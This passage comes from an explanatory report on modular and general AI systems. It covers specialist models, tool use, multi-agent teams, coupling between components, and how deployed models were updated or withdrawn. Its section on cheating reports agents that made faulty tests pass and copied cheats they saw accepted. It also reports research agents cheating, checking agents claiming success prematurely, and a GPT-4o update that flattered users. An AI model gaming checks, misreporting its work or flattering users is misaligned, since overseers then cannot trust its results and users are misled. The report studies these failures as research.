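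GPT-6.2 did better when it was given a known structure and only had to generate new amino-acid sequences for it. According to Faisal, 85 per cent of its designs for one target and 62 per cent of those for another bound. On two computer tests of docking, the prediction of how a small molecule fits into a protein, it scored 93 and 92 per cent, while the specialist model DiffDock-L scored 50 and 60 per cent. OpenAI warns that GPT-6.2 may have memorised some of the public structures used in its tests.

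On MotifBench, which tests whether a designed protein contains a required piece of structure, 43.7 per cent of designs by an unreleased OpenAI model passed, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. But the RFdiffusion model in this comparison was old. By December 2025 its makers had released a third version, which the Institute for Protein Design's *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025) describes as ten times faster than the second and at least as good as earlier tools on many computer tests.

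RFdiffusion3 also combines abilities that were previously split between separate models, such as designing enzymes and designing proteins that bind DNA. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing BoltzGen* describes a model that joins binder design with structure prediction. Specialised models in this field are becoming broader, though they still cover only molecules. It may be more useful to specialise a model in a whole science than in a single task within it.

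### Why broad training can help with a narrow skill

A general model might outperform a specialised one only because its developer spent more money on it. Michaud and colleagues tested whether breadth itself can help, using an artificial task small enough to control completely.

Each example was a row of 64 ones and zeros plus four switches. Each switch referred to a fixed set of four positions in the row, and the network had to learn which. With one switch on, the network had to say whether its four positions contained an odd or even number of ones. With all four on, it had to do the same for all 16 positions together. A network that has learned the four single-switch tasks can easily solve the combined task from their answers. For example, if the counts for the four sets are odd, even, odd and odd, the total must be odd.

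None of the 40 networks trained only on the hard task learned it within 2 billion examples. Of another 40 trained on the hard task and the four simple ones, 27 learned the hard task within the same limit, usually in fewer than 200 million examples. The broader training used more examples per step, but the narrowly trained networks failed even after ten times as many examples as the successful ones typically needed.

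Counting the possibilities helps show why. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Networks don't try every combination in turn, but the simple tasks let them find the answer in pieces, as the clicks let Simon's burglar open the safe one dial at a time.

Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a broad collection of text. Their result shows that some narrow skills need broader training, but not how many do. It also suggests that a specialised model may need training outside its specialty. A model that only answers medical questions, for example, may still need to train on plenty of ordinary language and arithmetic.

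A developer might then train a network broadly and keep only the part that does the desired job. This was difficult because the networks did not store their skills in separate places. When the team removed units to keep one skill and delete another, a little training could often restore some of the unwanted skill. How much the skills overlapped depended on the random starting weights. Extra training that penalised the use of many units separated the skills much better, and the team could then no longer recover the unwanted one.

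They also made small models specialised in Python code from Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model. For a given size and amount of new data, removing units and retraining the rest worked better than training a new model or using distillation. But after enough retraining, removing units at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python. The team found no distinct group of Python units that they could extract. They also didn't check whether the specialised models had lost their other abilities, which matters if the aim is safety.

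These findings support a limited form of premise 4. A specialist can match a general model at its own task, but the cheapest way to make one is often to start from a general model. The BAR experts and the medical models began that way too. Specialised parts made this way still depend on somebody maintaining the general model they started from.

### Price and upkeep

Most of these comparisons measure the best score a system can reach, which may matter less to a buyer than the cost of each answer. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* cites an evaluation in which systems of clinical agents were modestly more accurate than plain language models but used more than ten times as many tokens, and some took more than twice as long. A small model can be worth using despite slightly lower accuracy if it costs much less to run. But adding a small model doesn't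 always save money. DeepSeek removed a small helper model partly because it had to process each conversation a second time.

None of the comparisons measures the cost of upkeep. The studies report scores on a particular date, not how many hours a team spent keeping a model current or how often an update broke something. A simple calculation shows why the omission matters. Suppose a specialist costs *F* to build and *U* a year to maintain, and saves *s* on each request compared with a general model. If it stays useful for *L* years, it pays for itself when

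requests per year × *s* > *F*/*L* + *U*

With *F* = $200,000, *U* = $50,000 and a saving of one cent per request, a specialist that lasts four years needs more than 10 million requests a year to save money. It needs more than 25 million if a better general model makes it obsolete after one year.

How long a specialised model stays useful depends on its task. OpenAI's specialised contest model became obsolete within months, because a higher score always helps in a contest. A model that sorts invoices correctly can stay in use for years after a general model learns to do it slightly better, as long as the invoices don't change.

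## Experiments with tools and with several agents

A specialised part can be an ordinary program instead of a trained model. For example, a general model can pass some of its work to a calculator or a proof checker. Developers also divide work among several agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again.

### What happens in a tool call

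Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant where order 12345 is.

1. The shop's software sends the model the question together with a list of tools. One entry might contain the name "get_order", a sentence explaining that it looks up an order, and the input it needs, which is an order number.
2. Instead of answering, the model writes a structured request that names the tool and supplies the number 12345.
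3. Ordinary code outside the model checks the request and looks up the order in the shop's database.
4. The code adds the result, such as "shipped on 2 December", to the text the model has read so far. The model then answers the customer or calls another tool.

The database lookup keeps the shop's records out of the model's weights. When an order ships, an employee updates one row in the database, which avoids both retraining the model and the side effects of editing facts inside it. An engineer can test the lookup by sending it a thousand order numbers, without running the model. The shop can also switch to a different database with the same interface.

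A model that uses a tool still relies on skills stored in its own weights. It has to identify when it needs the tool, copy the right number and interpret the reply. Testing the database doesn't test these skills, and training can damage them. For example, Goedel-Prover stopped calling tools after it was trained to write proofs.

### A shared interface for tools

If every AI application connects to every tool in its own way, ten applications and fifty tools could need 500 connectors. With a shared interface, each application and each tool needs only one, or 60 in total. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is one such interface. A program called a server lists its tools, with a description and an input format for each. Any application that follows the protocol can fetch the list and send requests, whichever model it uses.

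OpenAI and Google adopted MCP in 2025. That December, Anthropic donated it to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, so the protocol no longer belongs to a single AI company.

Even with MCP, the model chooses a tool by reading its plain-language description. If the server's owner rewrites that description, the model may start calling the tool at the wrong times, even though the tool's code has not changed. Two tools with similar descriptions can also interfere with each other, even if they share no code.

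### The compound-system thesis of 2024

In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, published in February 2024, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues argued that the best results increasingly came from systems with several components, and that this would continue as models improved. Their colleagues at the data company Databricks had found that 60 per cent of applications built on language models used retrieval, in which a search component finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The paper gave four reasons for the trend.

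Two of these reasons have held up well. A model's weights can't contain today's news, and they can't limit each employee's answers to the files that employee is allowed to open, so a system needs search and access controls outside the model. Outside components also give developers more control by filtering the model's output or checking its citations. Neither reason depends on how capable the model is, which is probably why better models haven't weakened them.

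The argument that engineering improves results faster than training has held up less well. Zaharia and colleagues imagined a model that solves 30 per cent of programming-contest problems. Tripling its training budget might raise this to 35 per cent, while generating many programs and testing each one might raise it to 80. Google's AlphaCode 2 worked this way, generating up to a million programs per problem and filtering them. But in OpenAI's contest results, moving to the next general model, o3, raised scores more than a hand-designed selection procedure had, though o3 still used a simpler form of selection.

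The remaining reason was that each model has a fixed quality and cost, while applications need different combinations of the two. Many models now have a setting for how much they reason before answering, so a developer can vary both without adding a component.

The examples they listed have fared similarly. ChatGPT's web search and code execution are now ordinary features. AlphaGeometry paired a language model with a geometry program, and general models have since solved olympiad problems without such a program. Google reported that Gemini scored 90.0 per cent on a broad test of knowledge when a procedure sampled 32 answers and looked for agreement among them, compared with 83.7 per cent under ordinary prompting. Much of that gain came from extra computation, which a developer can now get by letting a single model reason for longer.

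Components that supply something a model's weights can't contain have therefore lasted better than those that made up for weak reasoning. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests treating new compound systems as early signs of what frontier models will later do by themselves.

Zaharia and colleagues also identified a drawback. To get the most from retrieval, developers would train the model to write queries that suit a particular search engine, and adjust the search engine to return results that model uses well. The more closely they fit the two together, the harder it becomes to replace either one alone.

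### When one model has too many tools

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for developers, warns that an agent may struggle once it has more than about 15 to 20 tools. It describes a company that connects one agent to its customer records, marketing software and messaging service. Each has 10 to 15 operations, so the agent has to choose among about 40, and it confuses similar operations on different services. Adding a tool can also make the agent worse at tasks that need only the old tools. This regression can occur even though the tools' programs are completely separate, because one model has to read all the tool descriptions and choose among them.

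The company could give each service its own agent, with a lead agent that passes on requests, but the lead agent may send a request to the wrong one. A simpler remedy is to let the model search for tools and load only the descriptions it needs. If 40 descriptions average 500 tokens each, they take up 20,000 tokens before the agent starts work. Anthropic says that searching can cut token use by up to 85 per cent, which would leave as few as 3,000 tokens, and that it also improves the choice of tool. The thresholds are rules of thumb from Anthropic's experience, and Anthropic expects them to shift as models improve.

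### Opposite advice in June 2025

Two companies gave developers apparently opposite advice in the same month. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a lead agent that divides a research question among several other agents, which search at the same time and report back. On the company's own research test, this system did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The account persuaded Willison (2025), a programmer who had previously seen little reason to run several prompts in parallel when one careful prompt usually worked.

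Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for a single agent. Its co-founder Walden Yan explained why in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). When several agents share a task, each has only part of the context, and information gets lost as they pass it on. In Yan's example, one agent draws the background for a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird and another makes the bird. Each can do a reasonable job, but their work may not match because neither has information about the small decisions the other made.

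The companies were mostly describing different work. Anthropic itself said that its design was poorly suited to most coding and to other tasks in which every agent needs the same context. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* compares the two accounts and concludes that reading is easier to divide than writing. Two agents can read different reports independently, but if they write different halves of a program, the halves have to fit together.

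Anthropic's result also doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work and how much came from using more tokens. A later Anthropic guide says that systems with several agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent doing an equivalent task.

### Teams compared on equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the effect of how agents are organised from the effect of how many tokens they use. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and total token budget. They tested 260 combinations of nine models, six sets of tasks and five ways of organising the agents.

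In one kind of team, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it. In another, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers without comparing them. The researchers also tested teams whose agents debated and teams that combined debate with a lead agent.

| Tasks | One agent | Team with a lead agent | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
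| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |

Debating teams did slightly better than a single agent on web research (34.7 per cent) and office tasks (66.4 per cent). Using several agents made almost no difference on average across all the tasks and types of team.

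Financial analysis divides easily among agents. One agent can read company filings while another looks at news about regulation and a third considers the effect on operations, and the lead agent then combines their findings. In Minecraft, a building game, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stones and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the supplies, though the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the supplies. Their messages used up tokens that the agents needed for planning. The two sets of tasks score almost the same on Kim and colleagues' scale of complexity, 0.41 and 0.42, so the opposite results seem to come from how well the work divides rather than how hard it is.

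The paper reports that independent agents "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a team with a lead agent. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of the extra effort that coordination failures caused. The number of failed tasks rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that more agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45 per cent of a set of tasks. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

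0.040 − 0.236 × (single agent's success rate, in standardised units)

which reaches zero at roughly that level. It makes sense that a team has less to add when one agent already does well, but the threshold is shaky. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 0.236 also lost its statistical significance when the researchers allowed for having only six sets of tasks. There are exceptions in the data as well. Debate helped with office tasks, where the single agent was well above 45 per cent, and a lead agent hurt on command-line tasks, where it was below.

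Two features of the experiment limit its relevance to modular AI. The budget was small, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt, so every message between agents noticeably reduced the tokens left for reasoning. Anthropic's research system had no such limit, which may explain much of its better result. The agents in a team were also usually copies of one model with different instructions, so the experiment tested the division of work more than the use of specialised models. In 13 trials that mixed models on web research, teams with a lead agent averaged 12.6 percentage points worse than teams made up only of the stronger model.

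The strongest models in the main experiment, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well behind the best current models. Kim and colleagues report that the ranking of the arrangements was consistent on newer models, but the point at which a team of agents stops being worthwhile could easily have moved.

Very large teams also have drawbacks. In the same study, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when the agents debated. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. However, a less efficient team may still produce a better application.

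### How teams of agents fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of teams of agents into 14 types. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they drew on more than 1,600 annotated records from seven software frameworks for building such teams. The types fall into three groups: faults in the design or instructions, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of the result. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone wouldn't remove all of these failures, because a badly organised team can fail even if its members are capable. An earlier version of the study, described in *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), found that clearer roles and better coordination weren't enough to remove them all either.

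Many of the 14 types of failure can occur with a single agent, which can repeat a step it has already finished, stop too early or act against its own reasoning. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to its own agents' failures. Repeated steps made up 15.7 per cent of them and actions that contradicted the reasoning 13.2 per cent, while ignoring another agent made up 1.9 per cent and withholding information 0.8 per cent. These numbers describe one system and may not be typical, but they are a reason not to attribute every failure in a team of agents to the use of several agents.

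### The reliability of a chain

If a task has *n* steps that each succeed independently with probability *p*, and nobody corrects mistakes, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. For ten steps at 95 per cent each, that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

The same calculation applies to one agent taking ten steps and to ten agents taking one step each, except that the team also has nine handovers. If each handover works 99 per cent of the time, the team's chance of success falls to about 55 per cent. But each handover is also a convenient place for a check.

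Suppose a check catches a share *d* of the errors, the agent then tries once more, and the second attempt succeeds with probability *r*. Each step now succeeds with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *r*

assuming that the check never rejects correct work.

| Arrangement | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 95% | 60% |
| Catches 80% of errors; second attempt succeeds half the time | 97% | 74% |
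| Catches 80% of errors; second attempt succeeds 95% of the time | 98.8% | 89% |
| Catches every error; second attempt succeeds 95% of the time | 99.75% | 98% |

Even an imperfect check can therefore more than offset the harm from handovers. Running a set of tests adds little to the cost of a task, but asking another model to read everything may double it. A single agent can run the same tests after each step, so the benefit comes from checking rather than from having many agents.

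Whether errors are independent affects both the chain's success rate and the value of a second attempt. If the errors all occur on the same 5 per cent of tasks, the chain succeeds 95 per cent of the time without any checks. But a second attempt by the same model is then likely to fail in the same way as the first, which is why the second row of the table is so much worse than the third.

*The Six Sigma Agent* proposes a different safeguard, in which several agents do the same work and the system uses the answer they agree on. If three independent agents each succeed 95 per cent of the time, a majority is right about 99.3 per cent of the time, and ten such steps in a row all succeed 93 per cent of the time. The improvement depends entirely on the agents making different mistakes.

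### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how badly that assumption can fail. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code could not pass it. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example with code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

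When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Part of the effect came from one sentence in the instructions, which said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated. The cheat in the record also supplied a working method, which no honest solution could do.

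Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate helped if they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82 per cent when it showed that the system had accepted it.

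These results undermine the usual case for majority voting, which assumes that agents cheat independently. Suppose three agents each have a 7 per cent chance of cheating, and the system accepts whatever the majority submits. If they are independent, at least two will cheat about 1.4 per cent of the time. But if the other two see the first agent's cheat accepted and each then copies it 94 per cent of the time, a majority will cheat about 7 per cent of the time, which is no better than using a single agent.

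The shared record coupled Vaid's agents, and so did their weights, since nearly all were copies of one model with the same weakness. On a diagram they would still look like modules, because they had separate conversations and working copies of the code.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A team of different models might therefore stop cheats from spreading between agents, but Vaid didn't test a mixed team. The ranking of models may also depend on the setting, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

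The experiments used only programming problems with a deliberately faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Cheating can also start without anyone planting it. In *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, skybrian quotes a September 2026 paper about 100 agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. Some agents began to cheat when they reached the harder conjectures. Some others complained, but nobody was monitoring where they sent their complaints.

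A narrower interface seems to limit the spread of cheating. When an agent that had seen a cheat accepted went on to a new problem in the same conversation, it cheated 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, it cheated 39 per cent of the time.

### What separates well and what needs shared context

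A function is easiest to separate when the request and answer are short and someone can check the answer. Arithmetic, database lookups and proof checking meet this description, and searching can too. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent reads more than 2,000 tokens of a customer's order history and passes on a summary of 50 to 100 tokens, so the main agent can work on the customer's technical problem without reading the full history. However, someone has to decide in advance what the main agent will need, and the summary has to include it.

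Independent lines of research, such as market trends in Asia and in Europe, also suit separate agents. So does testing, because a tester can run a program without knowing why its author wrote it that way. Anthropic warns that checking agents tend to report success after one or two tests pass, so their instructions have to require the full set.

Separate agents are poorly suited to planning, writing and testing one feature of a program if each has to understand the others' decisions. When Anthropic tried a team with a planner, a programmer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic advises dividing work by the information each part needs, not by job title. An agent that writes a feature should normally write its tests too, since it already has the information about what the feature is for. Parnas similarly objected to dividing a program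 by its processing steps.

Cognition has since moderated its position, writing in 2026 that a narrower class of multi-agent systems now works, in which several agents contribute ideas but only one at a time makes changes. ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale* reports that Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, 58 per cent of them severe. Cognition also trained a small model, SWE-check, only to find bugs. On the company's own tests it matches Claude Opus 4.6, a general model, and runs about ten times as fast. Finding bugs suits a specialist because it can read the code and return a short list of problems. The agent with information about what the rest of the program is supposed to do still decides how to fix them.

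## Records of deployed systems being updated, routed and withdrawn

A company may keep changing a product for years, while most experiments cover a single task or one round of training. Some of the most useful records of these long-term changes predate today's language models and describe systems that engineers had already divided into parts.

### Coupling between separately trained models

Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) reported in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, from their experience as engineers at Google, that machine-learning systems were quick to build but expensive to maintain. They attributed this partly to entanglement, which they summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned model mixes its inputs together, so a change in one input can alter how the model ought to use all the others.

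Suppose a shop predicts delivery times by averaging the forecasts of two models. Each is typically wrong by 10 minutes, and their errors are unrelated, so they partly cancel out. The average is typically wrong by

√(10² + 10²) / 2 ≈ 7.1 minutes

One team then improves its model, reducing its typical error to 9 minutes. But the new version relies on the same weather data as the other model, so the two now tend to be wrong on the same days, with a correlation of 0.9. The error of the average rises to

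√(9² + 10² + 2 × 0.9 × 9 × 10) / 2 ≈ 9.3 minutes

The shop can recalculate how much weight to give each forecast, but its best option is to ignore the unchanged model and accept an error of 9 minutes. Improving one model has made the other useless and the whole system less accurate.

Sculley and colleagues also warned about undeclared consumers, which are programs that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. If such a program has learned to adjust for forecasts that are always too low, correcting the forecasts will make its own predictions too high. A related problem arises when one team trains a small model to correct another model's output and a third team builds a further correction on top. Eventually, improving any one of the models can harm the system. One remedy they suggested was to train the original model to handle all the cases itself, which replaces several parts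 with one larger part.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one component can make a whole system worse, even after engineers retrain everything that depends on it. They used a system like those in self-driving cars, in which one model estimates distances by comparing images from two cameras, and other models use those estimates to find cars and pedestrians. The researchers tried two designs for each kind of detector.

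| Measure | With the old distance model | With the improved distance model |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the distance model (lower is better) | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Car detection, design A (higher is better) | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Car detection, design B | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrian detection, design A | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrian detection, design B | 43.02 | 43.10 |

The improved distance model was more accurate for nearby objects but less accurate for distant ones, and most cars in the images were fairly far away. The pedestrian result is more surprising, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes the improved model made less clear. When the researchers left distant pedestrians out of the training, both pedestrian detectors did better with the improved model than with the old one.

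The losses in car detection were only about one point, and a single system can't show how often this happens. But the models were still coupled through the kinds of error that one passed to the others, even though they had separate weights, separate training and an unchanged interface. Dividing a learned system into parts therefore doesn't guarantee that engineers can change one part without affecting the others. It does make the fault easier to locate and undo, since they can restore the old distance model and keep every other improvement.

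### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Customers who use a general model through a developer's servers depend on a component they don't control. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, the models were told to think step by step and say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version skipped the steps. That version nearly always answered that the number was not prime.

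Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied to an earlier version of the study, which tested only prime numbers. On such a test, a model would score 100 per cent by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime". Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 non-prime numbers and concluded that the March version had mostly been guessing "prime". In their view, the model's behaviour had changed but its ability had not, because fine-tuning mainly affects which abilities a model displays.

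The figures of 84.0 and 51.1 per cent come from the revised study, which included 500 non-primes, but adding them doesn't resolve this objection. Chen and colleagues drew the non-primes at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67 per cent of the non-primes in that range end in 5 or an even digit. Someone who called a number non-prime only if it ended in one of those digits would get all the primes and about 67 per cent of the non-primes right, for an overall score of about 84 per cent, the same as the March version's. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with any factor below 30, which rules out this shortcut. The revised test can't settle the argument because GPT-4 could have scored 84 per cent this way, though the match doesn't prove that it did.

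Guessing is a less likely explanation for the results of another test, in which Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many "happy numbers" lay in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6 to 35.2 per cent between March and June. Asking it to work step by step raised its accuracy by 56.6 percentage points in March but by only 3.2 in June, when it mostly gave a bare number. The June version may still have been able to do the calculation, and may have failed more often because it had stopped writing out the steps.

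The June version of GPT-4 did improve at some tasks, such as answering questions that require combining several facts, although GPT-3.5 became worse at those. Premise 3 predicts this pattern, in which an update improves some abilities and damages others. But OpenAI didn't publish what it had changed, so the study can't show which improvement caused which loss.

### Prompts that stop working

The difference between ability and behaviour matters less to a customer whose software depends on a particular prompt. In the code-writing test, the June version of GPT-4 often added text around its program. A person can ignore the extra text, but software built to receive only code will fail. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test penalised an attempt to be helpful and never checked whether the code was correct. That is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of programming ability, but the result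 still shows that an update can break software that relies on the model's output format.

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist who had used GPT to build interfaces to data, described the same problem in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Misra warned that a developer comes to trust a certain behaviour, which then changes without notice and makes the whole application malfunction.

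Some of this variation is ordinary randomness. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that the same version gave a different answer 2.8 or 7.0 per cent of the time when they repeated a question. But between March and June, 67.6 per cent of GPT-4's answers about happy numbers changed. The 2026 paper also describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in OpenAI's programming interface. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

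Customers can protect themselves from changes to a model by using a fixed version of it, similar to how Sculley and colleagues advised engineers to keep a frozen copy of another system's output. But in 2023 OpenAI kept fixed versions available for only a few months, so customers could only postpone adapting to a newer one.

### Three updates that went wrong

The best-documented reversal is that of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter its users. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the formal tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave more weight to those results and released it.

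By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to block future launches over behaviour problems, even when the numerical results looked good. OpenAI could recover quickly because it had kept the old model and could swap one whole model for another.

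OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that took much longer to trace, in which the company's models began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. The company later found that an optional personality called Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

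A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers given without those instructions. Some answers that mentioned goblins then became training examples for later models. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but the company had already started training GPT-5.5, which also had the habit. OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress the goblins in Codex, its coding product.

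Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a more serious fault could spread in the same way. A separate Nerdy model would have contained the fault at first, but it would still have spread if OpenAI had used that model's answers to train others.

The problems with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in spring 2026 had nothing to do with the weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces users' complaints to three changes in the surrounding product:

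- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long waits could make the program appear frozen.
- On 26 March it released code that was meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug made the code clear it at every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April it added a system-prompt instruction to keep answers short. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time, and found that this line lowered scores on one evaluation by 3 per cent.

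Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline in the model. Anthropic's tests missed all three, partly because, according to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's employees were using different builds of the program from the public one. In an outside audit of 6,852 Claude Code session records, Stella Laurenzo found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without studying it first.

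| Problem | Cause | Remedy | Time from release to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Training | Return to the earlier model | About 4 days |
| Goblins | A reward used in training | New rewards and filtered data for later models | At least 4 months |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | A default setting | Return to the old setting | 34 days |
| Forgetfulness in Claude Code | A bug in ordinary code | Corrected code | 15 days |
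| Weaker coding in Claude Code | One instruction in the system prompt | Removal of the instruction | 4 days |

Faults outside the weights were not always quicker to fix, since Anthropic took more than a month to reverse a setting. But its engineers could remove one instruction and keep everything else, whereas OpenAI had to withdraw a whole update. The instruction also shows a limit of modular products, because a shared prompt can couple models that have separate weights. Anthropic wrote it while preparing for Opus 4.7, an unusually wordy model, but the older Opus 4.6 received it too, and both did worse.

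### The rise and retreat of ChatGPT's router

OpenAI's GPT-5, launched in August 2025, was the most prominent test of a model router in a consumer product. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a group of models behind a router that switched to deeper reasoning when a question seemed to need it, so people would no longer have to choose from a long list of models.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5's switching mechanism was broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. OpenAI had also removed older models, and many users wanted GPT-4o back. Within days the company restored it and let people choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

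In September OpenAI began sending emotionally sensitive conversations to a more cautious model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that paying users were angry about receiving answers from a different model than the one they had picked.

The router got more people to use reasoning models. Shortly after launch, according to The Decoder, Altman said that use had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers. But on 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatic switching to reasoning for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. The company said that these users preferred the ordinary chat experience. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to cost in its headline. Both reasons may be true, because reasoning makes people wait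 and costs more to run. The change also ended the special handling of free users in distress. OpenAI justified this by saying that its newer fast model scored better on safety tests.

People might dislike even a fairly accurate router. Suppose 10 of every 100 questions need long reasoning, and the router identifies 8 of them but also sends 9 of the 90 easy questions to the slow model. It routes 89 of the 100 questions correctly, but 9 of the 17 slow answers are unnecessary, and 2 difficult questions go to the fast model.

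In August 2026 OpenAI removed much of the need for a router in ChatGPT. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) notes that ChatGPT had previously switched between separate models. For paying users, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol handled both quick and long answers, and a slider set the amount of reasoning. OpenAI wanted the tone to stay the same at every level, so that asking for more reasoning would not feel like talking to a different model.

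OpenAI also retired automatic switching to reasoning for its Plus and Pro plans on 14 September, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. By late 2026, it was telling these subscribers that even a request to "think harder" would not change the reasoning level. They have to select it themselves, although ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety. Users now do the router's main job, and a setting on one model does much of what separate models once did.

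### Routing for cost and for safety

Routing was growing among businesses while OpenAI was giving it up. *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, had 8 million users and 400 models in May 2026. In August the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion. Routing lets a business send simple requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model, or exclude suppliers that it doesn't trust with its data.

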